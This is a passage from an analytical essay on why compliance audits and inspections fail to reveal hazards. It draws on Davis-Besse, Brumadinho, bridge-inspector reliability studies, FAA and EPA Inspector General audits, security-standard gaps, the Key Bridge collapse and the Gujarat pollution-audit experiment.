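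Davis-Besse had a programme for finding and controlling boric acid corrosion, as the NRC had asked of all such plants since 1988. But boric acid stayed on the reactor vessel head from one refuelling shutdown to the next. The plant's staff attributed the deposits to leaks from flanges higher up, a known and less serious problem. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff showed rust and boric acid on the head to the NRC's resident inspector, who works at the site. Unlike any auditor at San Bruno, the inspector had seen a sign of trouble directly.

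The NRC's routine assessment of the plant did not make up for this. Since 2000 the agency had assessed reactors by combining its inspectors' findings with indicators that operators report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A thinning vessel head does not shut a reactor down, so a plant can report good indicators while the steel corrodes. The inspection findings could have included the deposits, but only if an inspector had recognised what they might mean and pursued it.

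Cleaning the head and examining the bare steel would have revealed the cavity. This work takes time during an expensive shutdown and exposes workers to radiation, which helps explain why a plant might put it off. The inspectors at Fern Hollow similarly measured the steel legs without first removing the rust.

The NRC appointed a task force of its own staff to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the NRC, the plant and the industry had failed to review and follow up relevant experience from other reactors, that the plant had not made sure safety issues received proper attention, and that the NRC had failed to use information it already had when assessing the plant's safety. The criticism of the NRC is more credible because an agency that investigates itself has a motive to blame someone else.

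Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations (NRC, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). Paperiello (2002), in *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report*, grouped the accepted ones into four categories: stress corrosion cracking, the use of operating experience, guidance for inspecting and assessing plants, and requirements for the barriers that contain the coolant. In February 2003 the NRC also ordered operators of pressurised-water reactors to inspect the bare metal of their vessel heads and test the nozzles for cracks, instead of assuming they would notice damage.

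Incomplete standards explain less about Davis-Besse than about San Bruno. The Davis-Besse licence prohibited operation with any leak through the metal that contains the coolant, so the plant had been breaking a clear rule. Meyer and Rowan's theory fits better, since the plant had a corrosion programme on paper while acid sat on the steel. It doesn't fit perfectly, because in their account outsiders avoid looking closely, whereas at Davis-Besse an outsider saw the deposits but did not understand what they meant.

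### Brumadinho: a stability declaration in dispute

A tailings dam holds back the wet waste left after a mine has extracted its ore. The mining company Vale operated the Córrego do Feijão mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, where a tailings dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and released about 13 million cubic metres of waste. The collapse killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children, as many Brazilian accounts do.

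Brazilian rules required a specialist auditor to declare each dam stable twice a year. Without a declaration, the operator had to stop using the dam. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, issued the last declaration for this dam four months before the collapse.

Engineers judge a slope's stability by its factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the strength it needs to keep from sliding. A slope with a factor of 1.0 is about to fail. The declaration relied on a factor of 1.09, according to the Brazilian news agency Folhapress in *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). By that calculation, the dam had 9% more strength than it needed. If the engineers had overestimated its strength by 10%, the true factor would have been 0.99 (1.09 ÷ 1.10). The same error in a slope with a calculated factor of 1.5, a common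 requirement for long-term stability, would leave a factor of about 1.36.

Errors of that size are easy to make with tailings. Engineers estimate the strength of a large, uneven mass of waste from a limited number of tests, and loose, wet tailings can suddenly lose most of their strength and flow like a liquid. A yes-or-no declaration does not show how small the margin is, because a dam with a factor of safety of 1.09 and one with a factor of 2 may both be declared stable.

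#### What the engineers knew

An expert forensic report quoted by Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, is the best evidence of what TÜV SÜD's engineers knew. The experts concluded that the dam was marginally stable and that both Vale and TÜV SÜD knew it. They also noted that Vale had hired TÜV SÜD as both a consultant and the external auditor. A court can accept or reject the experts' findings.

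Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais allege that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian office issued a false report. They rely partly on internal e-mails from May 2018. According to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), a Brazilian news article, the e-mails suggest Brazilian employees and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. Prosecutors also say other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam.

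The victims' lawyers allege a commercial motive. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), they cite internal documents from the same month, in which TÜV SÜD employees warned that the company might lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam. The lawyers also accuse the company of applying safety standards below international ones. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* contains a related allegation that employees found the dam short of the necessary stability factor and switched to new, faulty calculation methods instead of refusing the declaration.

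TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It maintains that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared them according to the law and technical standards, and that the German parent took no part. It adds that nobody has conclusively established a causal link between the certification and the collapse. It also points out that Brazilian authorities inspected the dam in November 2018 and found no safety problems.

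An inspector who walks along a tailings dam can see cracks, seepage and blocked drains, but not how much strength the tailings have left. A visit that finds no such signs is roughly as likely for a dam with a safety factor of 1.09, the figure calculated for Brumadinho, as for one with a much larger margin, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. Brumadinho is therefore an exception to the idea that auditors should go and look. Engineers who did not depend on Vale for work would have been most likely to expose the danger by repeating the calculation with cautious assumptions about strength. A fixed minimum factor would also have helped, because anyone could have compared 1.09 with it.

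Whether the prosecutors or TÜV SÜD are right, the declaration was poor evidence that the people below the dam were safe. If the prosecutors are right, the engineers knew the dam was unsafe and certified it anyway under pressure from Vale, and the remedy is independent auditors. Vale was paying the engineers' firm to assess its dam, and researchers had already measured how this arrangement affects auditors in other industries. If TÜV SÜD is right, the declaration complied with rules that allowed a very thin safety margin, and the remedy is a stricter standard.

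#### The court cases in 2026

A regional court in Munich is hearing the civil case under Brazilian law. iG reports that 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with the municipalities of Brumadinho and Mário Campos, are claiming more than €600 million. In May 2026 the court heard an expert on how Brazilian law applies. On 2 December it began three days of hearings with two Brazilian engineers and one German engineer from TÜV SÜD, to establish what risks they had identified and what they had based the declaration on. Folhapress reports that a geotechnical expert will assess whether a factor of 1.09 was adequate. The court will probably not rule before 2027.

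In Brazil, state prosecutors charged two companies and 16 people in February 2020. According to the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR, 2026), which campaigns for the victims, disputes over jurisdiction lasted until December 2022, when the case went to the federal courts. Hearings began in February 2026 and will continue until May 2027. Agência Brasil (2026), the public news agency, reported in January that 15 people could face trial, 11 from Vale and four from TÜV SÜD, and that the judge might then send the case to a jury.

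That count predates a ruling on Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman. A federal court had dismissed the case against him in March 2024 for lack of evidence that he was involved. The Superior Court of Justice overturned that decision on 7 April 2026 and allowed the prosecution to resume (Agência Brasil, 2026), but did not decide whether he was guilty.

German prosecutors are separately investigating a TÜV SÜD manager. They had not decided whether to bring charges when the Brazilian trial opened, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). In May 2026 they said they expected to finish by the end of the year or in early 2027. Folhapress, citing German media, reports that they did not go to TÜV SÜD's headquarters to collect evidence until 2024, and that a ten-year time limit could end the case. The prosecutors blame the delay on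 the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents.

### How investigators explain a failed audit

An investigator who blames an audit for an accident is claiming that a better audit would have prevented it. This is true only if a better audit would have revealed the danger and somebody would then have removed it in time. If a better audit had an 80% chance of revealing a defect, and the owner then had a 50% chance of fixing it in time, the audit would have prevented only 40% of such accidents.

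| Case | What auditors or regulators relied on | Did a rule already cover the hazard? | Check likely to have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Bruno | Plans, records and spot checks of the operator's database | Only partly, since old pipes were exempt from pressure tests | A pressure test |
| Davis-Besse | Inspections, the operator's figures and the belief that leaks would come to light early | Yes, the licence prohibited the leak | Cleaning the head and examining the bare steel |
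| Brumadinho | A calculated safety factor of 1.09 | In dispute | An independent recalculation with cautious assumptions |

The last column covers only the first part of the claim. In all three cases, someone already had information that could have reduced the harm. The CPUC knew in 2005 that PG&E had not properly considered shutoff valves. The NRC's resident inspector saw the rust in 2000. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the factor of 1.09, whatever they concluded from it. Better detection would have helped at San Bruno, where nobody seems to have known about the bad seam. But much of the failure in these cases came after someone had noticed something.

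The cases offer some support for Power's theory. The NTSB criticised the CPUC and PHMSA for audits that concentrated on verifying "paper records and plans" instead of examining how safety systems worked in practice. It also found PG&E's assessment of its own integrity programme ineffective. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reached a similar conclusion about the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, which exploded in 2005. Audits there had focused on whether a safety system was in place and did not check whether it was good, used or effective.

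The investigators did not set out to measure whether PG&E or Vale had shifted effort from maintenance to documentation, so their findings do not test the theory of measured and unmeasured tasks. The fact that the reports mention no such shift is therefore not evidence against the theory.

The framing of an accident report can also change the remedies that readers propose, as Heraghty, Dekker and Rae found in an experiment reported in *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018). A report on San Bruno that began with the auditors might lead readers to recommend better auditing, while one that began with the exemption for old pipes might lead them to recommend pressure tests. A remedy's popularity after an accident is therefore weak evidence that it addresses the main cause.

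### Why these cases cannot show how often audits fail

Investigators write reports about systems that failed. They do not write one about a pipeline that passed its audit and carried gas safely for another 40 years, and they usually do not write one about a pipeline whose owner repaired a bad seam after an auditor found it. A collection of accident reports will therefore describe many misleading audits and few successful ones, even if most audits work well.

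The strict audit in the earlier invented example shows how large this effect can be. It covered 10,000 bridges, of which 500 were unsafe, and 450 of the unsafe ones failed the audit. If the owners repair every bridge that fails, 50 unsafe bridges remain. If one in 50 unsafe bridges collapses in a year, one bridge would collapse, compared with ten without the audit. That bridge had passed, so investigators would correctly report that the audit had missed the danger, although it had prevented the other nine collapses.

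Under the lenient audit, 400 unsafe bridges would pass and eight of them would collapse. Under either audit, every bridge that collapsed would have passed, so even careful accident reports could not show which audit was better. To tell the audits apart, someone would need to know the number of collapses, the number of bridges, and how many bridges would have collapsed without an audit.

Accident reports can also make audits look better than they are, because some dangers never cause an accident. Davis-Besse would still have been rated a good performer if workers had not happened to find the cavity while repairing a nozzle. Other plants may have had serious defects that nobody discovered before the operator replaced the part or closed the plant, and any record based on accidents counts those cases as successes.

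Hindsight can also make a warning seem clearer than it was. The inspector at Davis-Besse in 2000 saw rust among many other things that might have mattered. An investigator starts with a hole in the steel and looks back for signs of it, so the rust seems an obvious warning. To judge how strong the warning was, one would need to know how many other reactors had similar deposits but sound steel underneath. If, hypothetically, ten reactors had such deposits and one of them had a cavity, a reactor with deposits had a 10% chance of a cavity. Even that chance would have been an excellent reason to clean the head and look.

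Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that people constantly adjust their work to the time, resources and conditions they have, often trading thoroughness for efficiency, and that the work usually goes well. An investigator who finds that such a shortcut preceded an accident has not yet shown that it was unusual or that it made the accident more likely, because the same shortcut may have preceded thousands of uneventful days.

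Judgements made before an accident can also be biased. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that hindsight may make a chain of events seem too probable after an incident, but that optimism may have made it seem too improbable beforehand. The 1993 conclusion about nozzle leaks appears to have been optimistic in this way, since it assumed that plants would detect leaks early. Discounting all of an investigator's conclusions as hindsight would leave such assumptions unchallenged.

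Some of the evidence is much less exposed to hindsight because people wrote it down before anything had gone wrong. PHMSA's protocol did not require a check of the database, the industry had concluded in 1993 that plants would detect leaks early, and TÜV SÜD had calculated a safety factor of 1.09. Hindsight is more likely to distort claims about what a competent person should have noticed, such as the NTSB's view that PG&E's bad data should have been "readily apparent". Researchers could test that view by giving the same records to experienced auditors who did not know that the pipe had burst and counting how many questioned the entry.

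## What repeat checks and re-read records reveal

Researchers can avoid much of the hindsight in accident reports by rechecking ordinary work. They can send dozens of inspectors to the same bridge, reread old files or go through a standard line by line. These studies test the assumptions behind a compliance audit: that a qualified inspector will see a defect, that the records are accurate, that somebody follows up on each problem, and that the standard covers the danger.

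### How far inspectors disagree about one bridge

National bridge inspections began in 1971, but nobody comprehensively tested their reliability until the late 1990s. For FHWA's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges. They all received the same information, instructions and tools. Six of the tasks were routine inspections, in which they rated the deck, the superstructure and the substructure (the supports underneath) on the usual 0-to-9 scale.

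On average, the inspectors gave between four and five different ratings to the same part of the same bridge, and they gave one part six. The researchers estimated that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of a part's average and 95% within two. Inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale. Compared with the researchers' reference ratings, they rated parts in good condition too low and parts in poor condition too high, so many ratings fell between 5 and 7.

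The spread matters most near the line between 5 ("fair") and 4 ("poor"). The 68% and 95% figures imply a bell curve with a standard deviation of about one point. If a bridge's average rating is exactly 4, about 31% of inspectors would rate it 5 or higher, and two inspectors rating it separately would differ by at least two points about 30% of the time. When Pennsylvania sends a second team to check the first, the teams could therefore disagree even if both followed the procedure. They could also agree on a rating that is too high, because inspectors hesitate to give low ones.

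Some of the disagreement may come from the rating scale. FHWA concluded that the rating definitions might not be precise enough for reliable results, and its staff saw that most inspectors had no systematic way to choose a rating.

Another task shows that combining several inspections can help. Teams dragged chains across a concrete deck and listened for the hollow sound of delamination, where layers of concrete have separated. The researchers had established that about 19% of the deck was delaminated, but only five of the 22 teams came within five percentage points of that figure. The areas marked by at least one team added up to 69% of the deck. The areas marked by five or more teams covered 21%, and they matched the researchers' own map fairly well. The teams drew on unlined paper and could not mark the deck, which probably made their individual maps worse. No state could afford to send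 22 teams to every bridge, but the result suggests that many of the errors were specific to individual teams and that a second or third inspection can correct them.

### Cracks that trained inspectors miss

Steel bridges develop fatigue cracks as traffic loads and unloads them over many years. In one of the FHWA's close-up tasks, inspectors examined welded details with small cracks more than 300 times and correctly identified a crack only 12 times. Seven of the 44 inspectors made all 12 identifications. Haste explains part of this, since about 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look.

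Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, tested inspectors on a wider range of cracks. At Purdue University in Indiana, they built a frame that imitated a highway bridge and hung steel specimens from it about 25 feet above the ground. Thirty inspectors from state and federal agencies and private firms used a lift to examine painted specimens containing 70 cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long. Some also viewed the frame from the ground, as in a routine inspection, and examined specimens of weathering steel, the rust-coated alloy used at Fern Hollow.

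| Inspection | Inspectors | Average share of cracks found |
|---|---|---|
| From the ground | 11 | 4% |
| Close up, weathering steel | 11 | 11% |
| Close up, painted steel | 30 | 65% |

The first two figures probably understate inspectors' ability. Some cracks were impossible to see from the ground, and rust gradually covered the cracks in the weathering steel. On a real bridge, those cracks would have kept moving and stayed visible. The researchers dropped both tests after 11 inspectors had taken them. The figures also don't explain Fern Hollow, where inspectors did record holes a foot wide.

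In the more informative test, on painted steel, the best inspector found 60 of the 70 cracks and the worst found 22. Inspectors had about a 50% chance of detecting a one-inch crack, and a 90% chance only at about 5½ inches, slightly longer than any crack in the test. Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that did not exist. Those who raised more false alarms did not find more real cracks, so caution alone does not explain why some inspectors found more than others.

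An inspector can follow the procedure correctly and still miss a crack. The procedure can specify the inspector's training, the date and how close to get to the steel, but it cannot guarantee that the inspector will notice a fatigue crack, which may be a thin line beside a weld, under paint and in poor light. All 30 inspectors had training and experience, yet one found 60 cracks and another found 22. An auditor who looked only at certificates, dates and completed forms could not have told those two apart. Knowing how many years of experience each inspector had would not have helped either, since more experienced inspectors did very slightly worse.

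Repeated inspections reduce the danger, but by less than they would if each inspection were independent. Some cracks are hard for everyone to see, so a second inspector is likely to miss them too. If every inspection had an independent 65% chance of finding a crack, two inspections would miss about 12% of cracks (0.35 × 0.35), three would miss about 4%, and the chance that all 30 inspectors would miss a particular crack would be less than one in a trillion. All 30 actually missed three of the cracks, including one 3¼ inches long. Inspecting again later helps more, because a growing crack becomes easier to find. Each extra inch raised the chance of detection by about 16 percentage points.

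The 65% figure may not hold for ordinary bridges. The inspectors knew they were taking a test and that the frame might contain many cracks, which probably made them more alert than they would be on a bridge where they had found nothing for ten years. On the other hand, the cracks did not open and close under traffic, as real ones do. The difference between inspectors is stronger evidence, because they all saw the same specimens in the same order. Some cracks became harder to see during the study, but inspectors tested on consecutive days also performed very differently.

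Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical test before they work on bridges. One of the pass marks they discuss is finding 70% of the cracks, a standard the average participant would not have met. Such a test would also improve compliance audits, because a recent result would be direct evidence of whether an inspector can find cracks, while a record of course attendance shows little about that.

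### Missing safeguards in air traffic control

Auditors who never examine the equipment depend on records about it. In April 2026, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation reported on 45 computer systems that support air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs them, classes all 45 as "high-impact" and must protect them with the strictest federal set of security controls. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA’s security controls for high-impact systems* reports that the FAA had not fully implemented 1,836 of the 16,245 required controls.

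The FAA had implemented 88.7% of the controls, which could look like a good audit score. That works out to about 41 incomplete controls out of 361 required per system. The percentage weights every control equally, but an attacker may need only one weakness. Two systems with the same score could therefore face very different levels of risk, depending on which controls they lacked.

The count is also uncertain because it came from the FAA's system documentation. According to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*, the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed officials between October 2024 and January 2026. MeriTalk's *FAA Falls Short on Securing 45 Critical Systems, OIG Says* reports that 38 of the 45 systems lacked up-to-date documentation for the required controls, and that some controls did not appear in the records at all.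 The true number of gaps could be higher or lower than 1,836. Someone would have to test the systems to find out, for example by trying to log in through an account that the records list as closed.

The Inspector General asked the FAA to deal with both controls listed as "not implemented" and controls that assessors had marked "other than satisfied". The second label can apply to an installed safeguard that does not meet the requirement.

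The choice of standard can distort a score as well. For 15 of the 45 systems, the FAA had selected controls from an old edition of the federal catalogue. A system could fully comply with that edition and still lack safeguards that the current one requires.

The FAA also tracked some weaknesses only in its own database, so the department that oversees it had an incomplete list. The Inspector General said this made it harder to identify threats that several agencies might share. In August 2021, the same office had already reported that the FAA was not holding the people responsible for these systems accountable for fixing weaknesses.

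The FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations. FedScoop reports that many of the agency's systems would need major changes or complete replacement before they could support the missing controls. This plausibly explains why some gaps remained open, since air traffic control cannot stop while engineers rebuild it. It does not explain why the agency's records of those gaps were out of date.

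### Problems that nobody has to follow up

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the cleanup of America's most contaminated land under the Superfund programme. Many sites still contain dangerous waste after cleanup. These sites rely on what the agency calls engineering controls, such as a cap of clean soil over the waste or a fence around it. The EPA must review these sites at least once every five years to check whether the controls still protect people and the environment.

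For the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Engineering Control Issues at Superfund Sites* (2026), auditors read 1,284 site reviews from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The reviewers had recorded 235 official issues with engineering controls. The auditors found another 1,010 concerns that reviewers had described in the same reports but not recorded as official issues. Caps and fences were the most common subjects in both groups.

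When a reviewer lists a problem under "Issues/Recommendations", EPA guidance requires the agency to track it for corrective action. The problem goes into a national database, where managers can see whether it is still open. A concern that appears only elsewhere in the report has no database entry, and no one has to follow up on it. A site manager may still repair a fence or replace soil, but no system warns anyone if that does not happen, and the next required review may be five years away.

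Reviewers recorded 1,245 problems in 1,284 reviews, or nearly one per review. Only 19% of these were official issues, about one for every five or six reviews. The other 81% were listed as other concerns, so someone had seen and recorded them, as with the debris that inspectors at Fern Hollow wanted cleared.

Comparing sites by their official counts can also mislead. Reviews of federal facilities contained about as many official issues as reviews of other sites, but significantly more unofficial concerns. A reader of the database would think the two groups were in similar condition. Federal sites might really have more problems, or their reviewers might write down more minor observations.

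The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the agency had no specific criteria for deciding when a concern affects a site's protection and should become official, so two reviewers could classify the same patch of eroded soil differently. Managers might also struggle to find the unofficial concerns later, because some of the reports were not text-searchable.

The auditors call the 1,010 concerns "potential issues" because many resembled official ones and could reduce a site's protection if they got worse or nobody dealt with them. Some were probably minor, so the total is not a count of dangers that the EPA ignored. Filling the database with minor problems could also make urgent ones harder to spot. To measure the harm, auditors would need to revisit a sample of sites and compare the repair rates for official and unofficial problems. If the rates were the same, official status would matter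 much less than the Inspector General fears.

### What remains under perfect compliance

Even accurate records and reliable follow-up cannot make up for a weak standard. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues asked what could still go wrong if an organisation followed a security standard to the letter. They examined three American standards for protecting federal tax data, payment cards and the computer systems behind the electricity grid. The grid standard is one of a larger family and covers topics such as software updates, malicious code and access to accounts.

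At least three researchers read each standard line by line and recorded every passage that could leave an organisation insecure. They found 148 problems and rated each by how likely it was to occur and how much harm it would do. Readers of the same standard agreed closely, with reliability scores of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four compliance experts, two of whom covered the tax standard, then judged 49 of the problems against their own experience.

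| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Experts confirmed | Experts found plausible | Experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems, but 35 of those came from the tax and payment card standards. The expert on the electricity grid, who had helped write its standards, confirmed only one of nine problems and called seven plausible, meaning he had not seen them himself but thought they could occur. The evidence that perfect compliance leaves real weaknesses is therefore much stronger for tax offices and shops than for power companies.

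He confirmed a problem with logs, the records of activity that investigators use to reconstruct a break-in. The standard required companies to keep 90 days of logs, although skilled attackers can go unnoticed in a network for years. He explained that much of the equipment can store only a limited amount. Owners were also reluctant to add a separate machine for logs, because attackers could target it and regulators could fine the company over it.

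The researchers considered another omission more dangerous. They could find no rule that required power companies to try software updates on a test system before installing them on live equipment, so a company could install every update on time, pass its audit and still cause a power cut. An update that closes a security hole can also shut down the equipment it protects, and Stevens and colleagues cite a 2008 incident in which an update caused a nuclear plant to shut down.

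Some rules gave companies a reason to do less. The payment card standard required extra checks of certain optional monitoring tools, so a company could avoid those checks by not installing the tools. The researchers rated this a low risk, but the grid expert described a similar problem with higher stakes. Regulators could fine a power company up to $1 million a day for a violation, even one it had reported itself. He thought this discouraged companies from looking for weaknesses beyond what the standard required. His opinion fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, although one expert's account cannot show how often companies behave this way.

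The main objection to the study is that few organisations do only what a standard requires. The experts from New York City's cyber defence agency said their agency had extra safeguards against several of the problems. For example, a review board had to approve new software before an administrator installed it, although the tax standard did not require this. The grid expert said that other standards in the same family reduced some of the risks. The study is therefore much better evidence of what these standards permit than of what a typical organisation does.

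Nevertheless, all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, so the researchers' literal reading is reasonable. Organisations also prepare for the audit itself. The New York team spent about four months getting ready for one inspection. An assessor of payment card security said that companies often put off repairs and then assigned one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before he arrived. A clean result at such a company describes the network when it is in its best condition of the year. The American retailer Target, for example, obtained its payment card certification in September 2013 and suffered a huge data breach in November.

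The researchers also found no clear procedure for reporting a flaw in a standard. They tried nine times to reach the tax authorities and received only automated replies, but the payment card council accepted one of their recommendations for its next edition. The researchers' counts apply to editions from 2014 and 2016, so they cannot show how many of the problems remain.

### The Key Bridge and a calculation that nobody had to make

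On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and six road workers died. Inspectors had regularly examined the bridge under federal standards, which focus on whether the steel is corroding, the concrete is cracking or the riverbed is washing away around the piers. A pier with none of these problems can still be too weak to stop a large ship.

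Engineers estimate that danger with a separate calculation, which the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published in 1991. In its basic form, they multiply four numbers:

*AF* = *N* × *PA* × *PG* × *PC*

*N* is the number of ships that pass in a year. *PA* is the probability that a ship goes off course, *PG* the probability that a ship off course hits the bridge, and *PC* the probability that the impact brings the bridge down. The result, *AF*, is the expected number of collapses per year. For bridges it considers critical or essential, AASHTO limits *AF* to 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years.

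From 1994, federal rules required the designers of new bridges to take ship collisions into account. For older bridges such as the Key Bridge, which opened in 1977, AASHTO recommended calculating the collision risk, but nobody required it. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had not done the calculation. It had broken no rule, so even a flawless audit of the inspection programme would have found no violation.

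The NTSB did the calculation after the collapse and announced in March 2025 that the risk had been almost 30 times AASHTO's limit for a critical or essential bridge. The annual risk was about 0.003, or roughly a 3% chance of collapse over ten years. The owner could have calculated this before the accident from data on ship traffic and the strength and position of the piers. To prevent the collapse, it would still have needed to protect the piers or reduce the danger from ships in some other way.

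The NTSB also identified 68 other bridges designed before the 1991 guidance whose owners, like the Maryland authority, had no current assessment of the risk from ships. It did not conclude that all 68 were dangerous. Some owners might do the calculation and find a risk well below the limit.

### Corrective actions that change the paperwork

Even when an audit uncovers a real problem, the response may not make anything safer. *Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined the corrective actions that followed workplace safety audits and found that they tended to address documents and the management system more than serious hazards. The results fit Rae and Provan's theory of safety work. A company can close an action by revising a form, and its next audit will look better even if the work is no less dangerous.

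The two Inspector General audits from 2026 can be read the same way. The Transportation Inspector General made four recommendations to the FAA, all of which the agency could complete without installing any safeguards. The FAA should identify missing controls, analyse the effects and draw up plans to deal with them; update its security documents; enter all known weaknesses in the department's database; and track its efforts to fix the controls, recording their status accurately.

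The EPA's Inspector General made three recommendations. Two concern guidance for reviewers and the storage of reports. In the third, the Inspector General asks the agency to review the auditors' list of unofficial concerns and promptly correct those that may affect a site's protection. This is the only one of the seven recommendations that directly requires a change to the hazard, such as repairing an eroded cap.

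Seven recommendations are too few to support conclusions about audits in general, and both audits were largely about records, so recommendations about records were to be expected. Better records can also lead to physical improvements if people act on them. An FAA manager cannot budget for a missing safeguard that no document mentions, and the EPA's unofficial concerns are at risk of neglect because the agency does not track them.

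The FAA accepted all four recommendations and planned to complete them by 31 December 2026. An auditor who then checked only whether the FAA had completed them could report full compliance while most of the 1,836 controls were still incomplete. To learn whether air traffic control had become more secure, the auditor would have to count the controls the FAA had since put in place and test some of them.

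## Field experiments and outcome statistics

Researchers can test an auditor's report by repeating the measurements behind it. One team did this at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years, and at about half of the plants they also changed how auditors were chosen and paid. In the United States, other researchers have counted workplace injuries and hospital deaths to see whether outside checks reduce harm. This is a separate question from whether the reports are accurate. An inspection can prevent injuries even if a clean result is weak evidence of safety, because the inspector may get some hazards fixed and miss others.

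### The ordinary audit market in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily, because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Unlike the federal bridge reviews, these audits were supposed to measure outcomes, so an auditor who followed the procedure would learn whether the plant kept within the pollution limits.

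*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit market in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

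Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. The regulator considered them useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the ordinary one. The new system differed in four ways.

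The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when or where they would happen.

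In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers scaled the differences between each auditor's readings and the back-checks so that pollutants were comparable, then averaged them. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000 rupees, and an auditor could no longer earn more by reporting readings that favored the plant.

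Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Those readings showed how inaccurate ordinary audit reports were.

### What an ordinary pass was worth

Suspended particulate matter is a mixture of small particles and droplets that damages the lungs and heart. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Auditors also reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit lets an auditor pass a plant without drawing attention to it.

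Of every 100 such plants, 59 exceeded the limit, but auditors reported seven. At best, all seven really were over the limit, and the audits passed the other 52 violators (88% of the 59) along with all 41 compliant plants. In that case, 41 of the 93 plants that passed, or 44%, complied. The overall compliance rate was already 41%, so a pass raised the probability that a plant complied by at most three percentage points. The likelihood ratio of a clean result was at most 1.13 (59 ÷ 52), lower than that of the hypothetical lenient bridge audit.

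The same calculation works for all the pollutants together. The table uses Duflo and colleagues' estimates. Its last two rows are limits because the averages do not show which individual readings were wrong.

| All pollutants | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Back-check readings over the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Audit readings over the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors passed | at least 65% | at least 14% |
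| Likelihood ratio of a clean reading | at most 1.5 | at most 7 |

Some of the results are hard to explain by plants cleaning up only for the audit. Pollution varies, the back-checkers came on a different day, and plants knew the audit date in advance, so a manager could have run the cleaning equipment for the auditor and switched it off afterwards. An honest auditor would then have recorded a low reading. But plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and a general clean-up does not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. In addition, audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system.

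The 88% figure is less certain than the general pattern, because the researchers did not choose the ordinary plants for back-checks entirely at random. They wanted to include auditors who worked under both systems. The share of violators that passed could be somewhat different across all the plants.

The Gujarat case does not fit easily with theories of why audits fail. Power's account suggests that auditors should examine the work as well as the controls. The Gujarat auditors were supposed to do this, but many apparently did not, because the people who paid them had no use for accurate readings.

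### Honest reports and cleaner plants

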